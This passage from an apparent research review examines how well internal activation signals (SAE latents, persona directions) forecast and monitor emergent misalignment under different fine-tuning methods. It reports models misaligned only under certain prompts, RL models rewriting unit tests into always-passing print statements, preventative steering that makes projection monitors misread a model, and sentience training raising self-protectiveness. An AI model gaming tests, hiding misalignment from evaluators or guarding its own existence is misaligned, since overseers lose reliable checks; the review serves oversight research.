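A latent depends on the SAE as well as the model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations with different random starting weights. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them. SAEs that keep a fixed number of the most active latents, as OpenAI's does, were more sensitive to the starting weights than an older type. OpenAI's also has 16 times as many latents as the Llama SAEs, and larger SAEs tend to be less reproducible. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained SAEs with 15 latents, and 93% of them matched from one run to another.

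The amount of data used to train an SAE matters too. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemma 2 2B SAEs trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE, 2% of latents closely matched those of the 500-million-token SAE after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. The SAEs already reconstructed activations well with this much data, so good reconstruction doesn't mean the individual latents are reliable. In one loosely matched pair, one latent responded to medical words and the other to mathematical expressions and code. OpenAI's SAE had far more data than any of these, which should help.

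The lack of reproducibility may matter less for the latents that affect behavior. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that the latents that recur across runs carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The ones that don't recur are mostly rare and respond to surface details of the text. As a group, they tend to occupy the same region of activation space in each run, though each SAE divides that region differently.

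Latent 10 has a large effect on behavior, so it is more likely than most latents to reappear in a new SAE, but Wang and colleagues report results from only one SAE, so this is untested. The open-weight study found several of the same features as earlier researchers, but it used SAEs that those researchers had trained. The overlap is therefore stronger evidence for the method of choosing features than for the features reappearing when an SAE is retrained. A developer who wants to keep monitoring a useful latent should save its direction rather than expect to find it again in a retrained SAE.

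### False alarm or hidden behavior

If latent 10's activation rises but the model passes its misalignment test, the rise may be a false alarm, or the test may have missed misbehavior. A small sample can miss rare behavior, since a model that misbehaves in one answer per thousand has a 37% chance of giving 1,000 clean answers in a row. The test may also not include the kinds of questions that elicit the misbehavior.

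Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional misalignment* that a fine-tuned model can seem aligned on standard test questions and still be misaligned under other prompts. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. They then asked the same questions with a system prompt telling the model to put its answer in a Python string, as if filling in a coding template. With 20% insecure code in the training data, 22.3% of answers were misaligned under this prompt, and some were misaligned even with 5%. The misbehavior was as broad as in ordinary emergent misalignment, but it appeared only when the prompt resembled the bad part of the training data.

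The resemblance can be hard to guess. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes in which the fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient and all the other dishes were safe. With 20% poisoned recipes, the model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Someone who hadn't seen the recipes would have no reason to test the model with questions about fishing.

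Conditional misalignment can also remain after attempts to repair a model. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. The model gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test, but the rate under the coding prompt was about ten times higher, though still only 0.41%. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues used correct health advice to repair a model trained on insecure code, misaligned answers almost disappeared, but the toxic persona latent didn't return to its original level.

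Having users explicitly request the insecure code in the training data prevents most of the misalignment that appears in ordinary tests, but some can remain in other contexts. When GPT-4.1 was trained on requests for insecure code for teaching purposes, it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time if the test question included a similar note about preparing material for a class. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%.

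These results make it plausible that a hidden problem explains a raised latent. They don't show that latent 10 detects such problems, because Dubiński and colleagues tested only behavior. Dubiński and colleagues also mixed their bad examples with chat, whereas Wang and colleagues mixed insecure code with secure code.

The open-weight study gives a reason to expect some false alarms, because a feature that can cause misalignment may rise without causing it. The researchers took 23 features that could cause misalignment and, for each one, fine-tuned a model on the 1,000 web pages that activated it most. The targeted feature rose in 21 of the 23 cases, and in eight it was among the 200 largest increases. But the training didn't produce coherent misalignment. These models weren't typical, though, since many of their outputs resembled web text instead of answers, and the researchers didn't test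 them with prompts resembling the pages.

A fair test would use models trained on different mixtures of insecure code and chat, along with controls trained on secure code and chat. Researchers would measure latent 10 on ordinary questions, then ask the same questions with the coding prompt. If the latent's level on ordinary questions predicted the amount of misalignment under the coding prompt, it would be detecting something that the standard test misses. Until someone does this, a developer who sees the latent rise should inspect the training data and write test questions that resemble it, but shouldn't reject the model on that evidence alone.

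### A signal from the first training step

Wang and colleagues compared only finished models, while Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for a signal in the first update. He used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and a set of questions, each with one misaligned answer and one aligned answer of similar length. For each question, the margin *M* is the log-probability of the misaligned answer minus that of the aligned one. A rising margin means the model is moving toward the misaligned answer, even if it still never writes it.

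The optimizer, Adam, starts by moving every weight by the same amount in whichever direction lowers the training loss *L*. The first step therefore has the direction *u* = −sign(∇*L*), and its effect on question *i*'s margin is proportional to

*R*ᵢ = ∇*M*ᵢ · *u*.

Suppose a model has two weights, where the gradient of *L* is (0.3, −2) and the gradient of *M* is (−1, 4). Then *u* is (−1, 1) and *R* is 1 + 4 = 5, so the first step moves the model toward the misaligned answer.

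Nadaf calculated this score for 75 groups of questions and then trained the model for 375 steps. The score correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with how far each group's margin moved. In 69% of the groups, the score was higher for insecure code than for the same code written at the user's request.

The correlation is high, but it compares questions within a fine-tune, not one fine-tune with another. Nadaf points out that the score mostly predicts how easily a question's margin moves under either kind of training. Training on requested insecure code also raised the average margin. Ordinary chat data scored higher than insecure code (0.0233 compared with 0.0192 on a common scale), so a threshold low enough to flag the insecure code would also flag harmless chat.

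The final behavior didn't match the expected order either. A judge graded 400 answers from each model and rated 1.8% to 5.2% of them misaligned for the models trained on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on requested insecure code. The first step contains information about which questions training will affect most, but a developer couldn't have used it in this experiment to decide which run to stop.

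### Reading the difference without an autoencoder

Model diffing can be done without an SAE, and even without prompts related to the fine-tune. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 random web texts. They calculated the average difference between the two models' middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. They then translated this difference into words and, separately, used it to steer the fine-tuned model.

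One of the researchers' models had learned a preference for cats from fine-tuning on lists of numbers. This hidden preference was easy to find after training. The words that best matched the difference between the model's activations before and after fine-tuning included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered the model with this difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the reply mentioned coffee for cat lovers.

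The researchers gave these results to GPT-5 and asked it to work out how each of 33 models had been fine-tuned. When it could also ask the models five questions, it correctly identified the general purpose of the training in 91% of cases. Without the activation differences, it did so in 39%, even with 50 questions. Its answers earned one of the two highest grades for detail in 30% of cases with the differences and 1% without them. Emergent misalignment was harder to identify. From the activation differences and steered answers alone, GPT-5 reliably recognized bad training data or strange behavior in three of the six misaligned models.

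Minder and colleagues think the traces are so clear because the models have overfitted. If every training example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking even when the input is an unrelated web page. To test this, they took the fine-tuned model's activation along the direction of the difference between the two models and replaced it with the original model's. This made all three models tested worse on the fine-tuning data and two of them better on ordinary web text.

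More varied training data should therefore weaken the traces, and it did. Adding 4,000 ordinary web texts to 40,000 training documents about false facts made the traces much harder to read. With equal amounts of each, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify even the general topic. Broad chat training left little or no trace. Adding web texts sometimes also made the model learn the false facts less well, which may partly explain the weaker traces.

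Mixing in harmless data can therefore hide the traces of training from this kind of diffing, just as it can hide misalignment from behavioral tests. Latent 10 did rise when only 5% of the data was bad, but the other 95% was on the same subject. A developer preparing a general-purpose model would use much more varied data, and it is unknown whether the latent would still rise enough to notice.

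## Whether the signal survives a change of training method

A developer who has tested a persona direction on LoRA runs may later switch to full fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A forecast made only from the data and the direction will stay the same after the switch, but it may no longer be accurate. That depends partly on whether movement along the direction causes the trait. If training produces the trait by moving activations along the direction, the forecast should hold as long as the new method also works this way. If the movement is only correlated with the trait, almost any change to the training recipe could break the correlation.

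### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Drake and Eberstadt, who compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, also tested different LoRA ranks in Qwen2.5-32B. The table shows how closely the average change in activations lined up with their misalignment direction, and how often the trained model gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code.

| Training method | Cosine with the direction | Misaligned answers |
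|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 0.17 | 10.4% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 0.11 | 5.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | −0.10 | 0.3% |

The cosine of −0.10 comes from a single run. Over four full fine-tuning runs the mean was −0.073 ± 0.022, so the sign is reliable. But full fine-tuning on secure code produced nearly the same figure (−0.065 ± 0.011), so the movement away from the direction is drift rather than a response to insecure code. LoRA, by contrast, moved activations toward the direction on insecure code and hardly at all on secure code.

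A projection difference would be the same for all four training methods. Cosines with the direction, measured after training, do better because they put the methods in the correct order. The test somewhat favors the cosines, since the researchers built the direction from the answers of LoRA-trained models.

Full fine-tuning did teach the task. The rate of insecure code in the model's programming answers rose from 3.1% at step 11 to 13.9% at step 67, while broad misalignment stayed at or below 0.75% at every checkpoint. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that full fine-tuning has enough freedom to learn vulnerable coding as a separate skill, whereas a low-rank update does not, so low-rank training instead strengthens an existing character who would write such code.

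To test this, they measured how the training loss changes when they steer along the direction. Before training, steering toward it lowered the loss on insecure code (a slope of −0.52) more than the loss on secure code (−0.37), and a random direction had almost no effect. After full fine-tuning, the slope on insecure code was −0.004, so steering toward the direction barely helped the model fit the data. This supports their explanation, but the slope before training still can't predict how LoRA and full fine-tuning will differ, because both start from the same model and so have the same initial slope.

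The slopes after full fine-tuning ranked four datasets correctly by misalignment rate. Their sizes were 0.004 for insecure code (0.1% misaligned), 0.106 for dangerous sports advice (6.4%), 0.130 for risky financial advice (13.9%) and 0.150 for bad medical advice (21.7%). A random ordering would match one time in 24. But the measurement failed in the 7-billion-parameter model, where full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 24% of answers misaligned and the slope was only 0.013.

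As the medical results show, full fine-tuning isn't always safe. GPT-4o became misaligned after full fine-tuning on insecure code, while the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models stayed at about 2% misalignment or below with LoRA at every rank. So the effect of the training method depends on the model and the data. Subliminal learning also depends heavily on LoRA, but Mukherjee and colleagues found little difference between the two methods in how unsafe answers spread. The learning schedule may matter less. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested several schedules and found no strong run that stayed better aligned at a similar training loss.

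The direction can also depend on the dataset. Drake and Eberstadt built one from each of the four datasets and compared them after whitening, which rescales activation space so that high-variance entries don't dominate. The code and medical directions had a cosine similarity of 0.27, and the other pairs had 0.12 or less. Rebuilding the code direction from separate LoRA runs gave similarities of 0.75 to 0.84, so noise can't explain the gap. Removing the medical direction from the medically trained model reduced its misalignment, but removing the code direction didn't. Nadaf found far more similarity among three LoRA fine-tunes on medical, financial and sports advice, averaging 0.90 by a different measure. A developer who monitors one direction for every dataset is assuming that Nadaf's result is more typical.

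### Removing a direction, subtracting it and constraining the gradient

Researchers have tested whether a direction drives the change by interfering with that direction during training, then evaluating the model with the interference switched off. Three ways of interfering sound similar but do different things. Let *h* be an activation, *v* a direction of length 1, and *g* the gradient of the loss with respect to *h*.

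- Removal replaces *h* with *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*, so its projection is always zero.
- Subtraction replaces *h* with *h* − *cv*, which lowers the projection by a fixed amount *c*.
- A gradient constraint leaves *h* alone and changes the component of *g* along *v*, either deleting it or forcing its sign.

Suppose the original model's projection is 1 and fitting the training answers requires 3. Ordinary training raises the projection to 3. If the researcher subtracts 4 throughout training, the weights have to produce 7 for the later layers to receive 3, and the projection is 7 once the subtraction stops. If the researcher adds 4 instead, the projection ends at −1. If the researcher removes the projection, the later layers receive 0 whatever the weights produce, so changing the projection doesn't improve the fit and the model has to fit the data some other way. This is only a rough guide, because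 real models have many layers and can fit the data in other ways.

The table shows the main results. The figures from Drake and Eberstadt and from Nadaf are percentages of misaligned answers. Those from *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) are scores for evil out of 100.

| Study, model size and training | Change during training | Without it | With it | Random direction |
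|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drake and Eberstadt, 32B, LoRA on insecure code | Removal | 4.75% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Nadaf, 14B, LoRA on bad advice | Removal | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Drake and Eberstadt, 7B, full fine-tuning on bad medical advice | Subtraction | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5–19.4% |
| Grant and colleagues, 7B, LoRA on evil answers | Addition | 91.7 | 33.3 | about 90 |
| Grant and colleagues, same data, shorter training | Gradient component deleted | 90.0 | 89.6 | 90.2 |
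| Grant and colleagues, same data, shorter training | Gradient forced against the trait | 90.0 | 0.5 | 91.5 |

The removal results are good evidence that LoRA training uses these directions to produce broad misalignment, since removing random directions made almost no difference. Drake and Eberstadt's model still learned the narrow task, writing insecure code in 8.0% of coherent programming answers compared with 10.4% for the random control. They ran each version only once.

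Nadaf found a larger effect, but with a worse side effect. He had the model read identical answers under two system prompts, one describing a reckless speaker and the other a careful one, and took the main directions in which its activations differed. Because the answers were identical, their length couldn't affect the result. Removing these directions throughout training eliminated broad misalignment, but the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give. Nadaf acknowledges that he may have removed its ability to play any kind of bad character. Removing the directions only after training reduced misalignment by 36%, so the directions seem to matter more for forming the behavior than for expressing it.

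Using subtraction to steer the full fine-tune away from the misalignment direction raised misalignment, to 51% in the first run and 49.7% on average over three. Drake and Eberstadt attribute this to the optimizer compensating, as in the example where the model ends at 7. The random controls stayed at or below the ordinary rate, so this direction must have some role in the medical case. But the result can't be compared directly with the removal result, because the experiments differ in model size, data, training method and operation. A direct comparison would apply both operations to the same fine-tune.

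They also steered toward the direction during a full fine-tune on code, and this produced no more misalignment than random steering. They conclude that pushing along the direction isn't enough to make training produce the behavior. But by their compensation argument, adding the direction leaves the weights less to learn, so we would expect this result even if the direction were enough.

### A defense that misleads the monitor

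Adding a trait's direction during training is a defense called preventative steering, and Grant and colleagues' results fit the compensation account well. Ordinary training on evil answers raised the model's projection onto the evil direction by 5.7. After training with the direction added, the projection was 7.0 below the original model's.

The model trained with preventative steering still scored 33.3 for evil, about the same as one trained with inoculation prompts, which scored 31.6 and whose projection had risen by 2.2. A developer who monitored only the projections would conclude that the first model had become less evil than the original and the second slightly more evil. The link between projection and behavior that holds after ordinary fine-tuning no longer held once the developer had steered along the same direction.

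The gradient experiments show why a forecast can fail even when the direction affects the trait. Forcing the gradient against the evil direction prevented the trait almost completely, and forcing it the other way made a model trained on harmless data score 97.7 for evil, though its answers became much less coherent. Yet removing the gradient's component along the direction changed nothing, so training can produce the trait without it. Nadaf got the same result when he deleted his persona directions from the gradient of the weights, with misalignment at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the deletion. One possible reason is that other weight changes alter the inputs to the weights that already write along the direction.

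A weak or negative gradient along a trait's direction therefore does not guarantee safety. Forecasts based on the gradient's sign would have been wrong in two cases. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first gradient on sycophantic data pointed very slightly away from the sycophancy direction, but ordinary training still raised the sycophancy score to 94.1. In Qwen3-4B, the gradient on hallucination data pointed away from the hallucination direction, but the trained model scored 99.2 for hallucination.

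The same measurement was better at predicting which defense would work. Before training, Grant and colleagues found that adding the evil direction turned the gradient against both evil and sycophancy, while adding the sycophancy direction turned it only against sycophancy. The results after training matched this pattern, as the evil direction cut sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2, but the sycophancy direction cut evil only from 91.7 to 81.4. One exception was the hallucination direction, which shifted the gradient strongly in Qwen2.5-7B but barely protected the model. All of these experiments used LoRA.

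### What else preventative steering changes

A direction built for one trait can also affect others. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three Qwen and Llama models on data that encouraged hallucination or sycophancy. During fine-tuning, they added the direction for the encouraged trait at various strengths. They then tested how often the models complied with harmful requests.

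Steering against hallucination had more effect on refusal than on hallucination. In Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate of attacks from the HarmBench test fell from 72.3% to 4.4% at the highest strength, while hallucination scores stayed at 70 or above in all three models. Most of the fall in attack success came at strengths where the hallucination score was still above 96. Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. In the Llama model, the HarmBench attack success rate rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, but compliance with unsafe requests in another test, XSTest, fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the HarmBench rate showed no net change, while compliance with unsafe requests in XSTest rose from 42% to 59%.

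Tang and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that persona vectors may be partly entangled with refusal. But the audit used one run per setting and tested no random directions, so it can't show that the effect is specific to the trait directions. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data had also badly damaged refusal before any steering, and adding almost any large vector might have interfered with that damage. It is clearer that a developer who checked only MMLU, a test of general knowledge, would have missed all of these changes, because MMLU accuracy moved by at most 2.1 points within any series of runs.

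Preventative steering can also block things the developer wants the model to learn. *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (2025) taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. Ordinary fine-tuning brought accuracy on those facts to 93% but made the model hallucinate more. Enough preventative steering to cancel the extra hallucination reduced accuracy to 79%, while steering the finished model instead reduced it to 37%. Grant and colleagues trained a model on evil answers written entirely in capitals. At the strength they used for most experiments, preventative steering cut the share of capitals from 99.4% to 50.8%.

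### Training methods that leave fainter traces

Even when two models behave alike, the activations of one may be much harder to interpret. For *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues trained 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as believing false facts about baking cakes or mentioning submarines when a conversation turned to the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted the amount of data and the learning rate until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried to identify the quirk from the models' activations, using steering and three ways of translating activations into words.

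How well the tools found quirks varied greatly with the training method, and no ranking of methods held across all quirks, models and tools. Two patterns were fairly consistent. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers had built them into the model's original preference data instead of adding them in a separate fine-tune afterward. They were harder still to find in models trained to imitate the answers of a model that already had the quirk. The models had only about a billion parameters, and the study didn't test persona vectors. Still, the results are a good reason to doubt success rates measured only on models made with separate, narrow fine-tunes, as most models in this field are.

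The size of an internal change also needs to be compared with the differences between repeated runs. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder on Qwen3-1.7B to find pairs of latents, one at an earlier layer and one at a later layer, that tend to be active together. They kept the 10,000 strongest of these links and counted how many changed. The table converts their distances into approximate numbers of links.

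| Training | Links that differ from the original model | Links that differ between repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, LoRA | 294–317 | 175–194 |
| Preference-based (DPO), LoRA, 29 steps | 161–181 | 154–170 |
| Reinforcement learning, all weights | 172–197 | 180–201 |

Supervised fine-tuning clearly changed the model more than a new random seed did. The result for preference training was borderline. Reinforcement learning changed the model no more than its own runs differed from each other, even though it had improved the model's accuracy on its task. These links describe general structure rather than any one trait, so a persona direction might still reveal a change that doesn't show up in them. But a developer who found that 180 links had changed after reinforcement learning couldn't attribute that to the training data.

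### Reinforcement learning

The most direct test under reinforcement learning is *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026). Wu and Tang trained two models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on programming problems. They rewarded code that passed a set of tests, but the models could also rewrite the tests. At first the models did so, but their code failed the rewritten tests too. They went back to solving the problems honestly, had little success, and after about 25 training steps began replacing the tests with print statements that always passed.

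Wu and Tang built a direction for taking shortcuts from 60 pairs of sentences unrelated to programming. The projection onto this direction rose with the rate of cheating and stayed flat in runs where the models couldn't edit the tests. The direction separated cheating answers from the rest with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for directions representing verbosity, formality and code style. Directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated tracked cheating less well. Directions rebuilt after training had cosine similarities of at least 0.99 with the originals, so a developer could keep using the originals.

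This is encouraging, especially because the sentences came from outside programming. But the projection rose along with the cheating, so it gave no early warning. A simple check for edited tests would have caught the same answers. A stable direction also doesn't guarantee stable behavior. The persona vectors that Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied kept working after post-training too, but the model's tendency to express the traits changed, and most of the suppression happened during DPO.

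Wu and Tang also reduced the reward for answers that scored high on the shortcut direction. This gives the model an incentive to lower the score while still cheating. They tried to limit this incentive by giving no bonus for unusually low scores, but a developer who trains against a signal still needs a separate way to check the behavior.

*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) restricts how the weights can change. The researchers first train briefly on clean examples, find the main directions in which the weights move, and then confine reinforcement learning to those directions. This delayed cheating substantially. It may have had an effect because the constraint is much tighter than Nadaf's, which blocked a few directions and left training free to use all the others.

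Real post-training combines several methods, which makes forecasting even harder. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked how habits that the Tulu 3 models learned in supervised fine-tuning changed during preference training and reinforcement learning. Some grew stronger and others weaker, but they generally didn't disappear. The researchers found no simple rule to predict which would happen, so a forecast that is correct for supervised fine-tuning may not hold for the released model.

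### Checks before using a direction with a new recipe

The most useful check is a small trial with the exact recipe, including the LoRA rank, optimizer, number of steps and prompt template. The developer trains on a dataset already known to cause the trait and on a matched clean one, then compares the projections. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiments, this would have shown a clear difference under LoRA and almost none under full fine-tuning on code. If the known bad dataset produces the trait without moving the projection, the direction is no use as a monitor for that recipe. If that dataset doesn't produce the trait, the trial doesn't test the direction, and the developer needs another dataset.

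Developers should run each version several times with different random seeds. Chen, Le and colleagues prove a limit on what reruns can establish without further assumptions. Even if training changed the model no more than a new seed does, all *k* runs could still lie farther from the original than any two lie from each other, with a probability as high as 1/(*k* + 1). That is 20% with four runs, and lowering it to 5% would take 19. Most developers can't afford 19 runs, so they should look for a difference much larger than the variation between runs and check that it appears in a second model. They should also compute all the activations on the same type of chip, because changing the chip altered the links about as much as changing the seed did.

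The developer can test whether the direction drives the trait under the new training method by removing it from the activations throughout a trial run, then repeating the run with a random direction that accounts for a similar share of the activations. The developer then tests both models, with nothing removed, for the trait and on the trained task. Removing the direction is a better test than subtracting it, because the model can compensate for the subtraction and end up with a worse trait.

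A developer who uses preventative steering should not rely on the steered direction as a monitor, and should run more than one refusal test alongside the usual capability tests. If post-training has several stages, the developer has to repeat the comparison between bad and clean data after each one.

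## Forecasts that do not look inside the model

Testing a direction under a new training recipe takes several training runs and access to the model's weights. A developer can make a forecast with fewer resources by having a language model read the dataset, looking up how often a failure followed earlier fine-tunes, or training a small model on the same data and checking how it behaves. An internal signal is worth the extra work only if it forecasts better than these methods or works where they can't.

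### When a failure counts as having emerged

In September 2026, Chen and colleagues released AlignmentForecastBench, a test of such forecasts with over 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, such as sycophancy, power-seeking and refusing harmless requests. Ten of the datasets each show one failure in one subject. For example, the answers in the finance dataset hide uncertainty, and those in the coding dataset are deliberately poor. The researchers removed answers that a monitoring model predicted a safety reviewer would flag. Six other datasets contain correct answers about subjects like astronomy and law. The remaining 16 are samples of two public instruction datasets, and flawed rows make up 10% to 50% of the data in ten of them.

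Each forecast concerns one model, one dataset and one failure mode. The failure counts as having emerged only if the rise in misaligned answers to the 200 multiple-choice questions is both statistically significant and large enough. For significance, the researchers use a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes by size and checks whether the increases outweigh the decreases. For size, the average rise must exceed a floor,

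*τ* = *μ* + *Kσ*,

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the changes in the same model after harmless fine-tunes. The researchers choose *K* separately for each model, so that harmless runs left out of the calculation cross the floor at most 5% of the time on average.

Suppose harmless fine-tunes raise a model's rate of sycophantic answers by 0.5 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and *K* is 2. The floor is then 1.3 points. A rise from 3% to 4% doesn't count, however consistent it is, but a rise from 3% to 5% can.

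Some models hardly drift, so their floors are close to zero and very small changes can count as failures. About 15% of the failures that emerged after training on datasets other than the harmless ones were rises of less than one point. Leaving such cases out of the test barely changed the best forecaster's score.

The researchers tested their forecaster on the five most capable models and nine datasets, none of which they had used to fit it. The failure emerged in 95 of the 426 test cases (22%).

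### Reading the data and adding base rates

Chen and colleagues first asked frontier language models directly for a probability. Each model received 100 rows of the dataset, a definition of the failure, a description of the target model and the rule for emergence. Their forecasts were poor (see the table).

| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Target model forecasting its own behavior | 0.448 |
| 17 frontier models, prompted directly | 0.48–0.65 |
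| Open model fine-tuned on past outcomes | 0.682 |
| How often each failure emerged in past runs | 0.713 |
| Frontier models shown weaker models' results on the same data | 0.72–0.76 |
| Scaffold combining a reading of the data with base rates | 0.801 |

Nearly all the improvement in the table comes from information about past fine-tunes. Stronger models have appeared since and might do better, but they still wouldn't have that information.

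The scaffold divides the work among several models. One language model samples 100 to 200 of the dataset's 1,000 rows and writes a short report on anything that might corrupt a model. Another reads the report and scores how coherently the data pushes toward each failure mode. This gives two of the four inputs: *γ*, the score for the failure in question, and *B*, the highest score for any failure. The others are *α*, the share of past fine-tunes in which this failure emerged, and *b*, how often the target model already picks the misaligned answer. A logistic regression combines them, with each input measured in standard deviations from its average:

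*p* = *σ*(−1.97 + 0.96*α* − 0.50*γ* + 2.40*B* − 0.19*b*).

Here *σ* is the logistic function. If all four inputs are average, the forecast is 12%. If *B* and *γ* are each one standard deviation above average, it rises to 48%, and if both are one below, it falls to 2%.

The negative weight on *γ* is an artifact of *B* and *γ* being almost the same variable (their correlation is 0.97), and the forecasts are just as good without *γ*. The weight should therefore not be read as evidence that data aimed at a failure makes that failure less likely. The large weight on *B* is more informative. A dataset that pushes strongly toward any one failure tends to cause many, as we would expect under the persona hypothesis.

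The scaffold's Brier score of 0.134 is about 23% lower than the 0.173 from always forecasting the base rate, a modest improvement for a method that has read the data. The scaffold's AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 when Chen and colleagues redrew the split between training and test cases 200 times.

A single AUROC can also hide what a forecaster is good at. The past frequency *α* alone scores 0.713, better than any frontier model that was only prompted. But for a given failure, *α* is the same for every dataset, so it can't help a developer choose between them. When Chen and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately within each failure mode, *α* scored exactly 0.5. A forecaster using *α* and *b* averaged 0.700 on this stricter measure, and adding the reading of the data raised the average to 0.800.

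Reading the data doesn't help predict how different models will respond to it. Within a single dataset, the AUROC was about 0.84 whether or not the forecast used a reading of the data. Chen and colleagues describe their forecaster as mostly an estimate of how hazardous a dataset is, with a weak correction for the model. But up to 40% of the variation in outcomes, including noise in the labels, came from particular combinations of model and dataset. Measurements of the model's activations might explain some of that variation.

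The benchmark doesn't show whether they would, because Chen and colleagues ran no method that uses activations. Several of the target models are proprietary, so outsiders can't see their activations. The closest substitute the researchers could run was *b*, the original model's error rate on the test questions, which scored only 0.410 alone. Since *b* is computed from the model's answers, its low score isn't evidence for or against persona vectors or projection difference.

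Base rates also help explain the frontier model's 86% accuracy on the surprising datasets from Ye and colleagues. The model named the behavior the dataset was built to produce in only 57% of trials. Most of its other correct answers were "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets in the study happened to cause. Someone who always gave that answer would have done slightly better than the machine-learning researchers, who were right in 63% of trials.

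### Filtering data with the forecasts

A forecaster that can tell which failures a dataset will cause might also help find the rows responsible. Chen and colleagues mixed 500 harmless rows with 250 rows of sycophantic business advice and 250 of deliberately poor coding help, then asked a language model to pick out the bad ones. Without the forecaster's signals, it found 2% of the poor coding rows, or 9% with a more neutral prompt. With the signals it found more, but still only 21%.

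The researchers then used the forecasts to remove 244 of 1,000 rows from UltraChat, an ordinary conversation dataset that had already passed content moderation. In each of four models, training on the remaining rows led to less misalignment on the multiple-choice questions than training on all 1,000. To check whether the choice of rows mattered, they also tried deleting 244 rows at random. The table shows how much fine-tuning raised the share of misaligned answers, in percentage points averaged over 15 failure modes.

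| Model | All 1,000 rows | 244 rows removed by forecast | 244 rows removed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

In GPT-4.1, random deletion worked better than filtering with the forecasts, and the order was the same when the forecaster selected rows a second time. In Qwen3.5-4B, random deletion doubled the misalignment. Removing a quarter of a fairly harmless dataset shouldn't do that, so variation between runs may explain much of the difference between the columns. There was also little misalignment to remove. When the researchers replaced 10% of the data with sycophantic rows, filtering with the forecasts cut the added misalignment by 26% in Qwen3.5-4B and 59% in Nemotron.

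The benefit was even less clear in conversation. Chen and colleagues used Petri, a tool in which one model converses with the model being tested and another rates the tested model's conduct from 1 to 10, where higher is more worrying. The original GPT-4.1 scored 2.82. After fine-tuning on all the UltraChat rows it scored 2.95, and after fine-tuning on the filtered rows, 2.91. These are averages over 1,500 conversations of up to 30 turns, but the difference of 0.04 between the two fine-tuned models is well within the noise. In conversations of up to 10 turns, the model trained on filtered data did slightly worse than the one trained on everything. A developer can't yet assume that a filter that improves multiple-choice results will improve behavior.

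### How training toward one trait changes others

The forecasts in AlignmentForecastBench are about whether a failure will appear. Hunter and colleagues instead tried to predict spillover, which is how much each trait changes when a model is trained toward a different one. Their October 2026 study covers 24 traits, including narcissism, cooperation, risk-taking and claiming to be sentient. They used Qwen3.5-9B, its pretrained base version and Nemotron-3-Super-120B.

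The researchers brought out each trait in up to four ways, depending on the model: a system prompt asking for it, eight example answers in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning on 50 example answers, and reinforcement learning that rewarded the trait. A judge scored the resulting answers on all 24 traits. Spillover from trait *A* to trait *B* is then

*S*(*A* → *B*) = score for *B* after bringing out *A* − score for *B* before,

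on a scale that stretches differences near the top and bottom, where judges' scores tend to bunch together. The researchers left out 24 of 240 runs because they had failed to move the intended trait.

Some of the spillover would be hard to guess. Fine-tuning on cooperative answers made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests, and fine-tuning on claims of sentience made them more protective of their own existence. The table shows how well various forecasts predicted the spillover from supervised fine-tuning.

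| Forecast | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tune on the other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt asking for the trait | 0.58 |
| Drift: the average effect of fine-tuning the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning toward the trait | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with its best instructions | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on data with no particular trait | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in human psychology | 0.32 |
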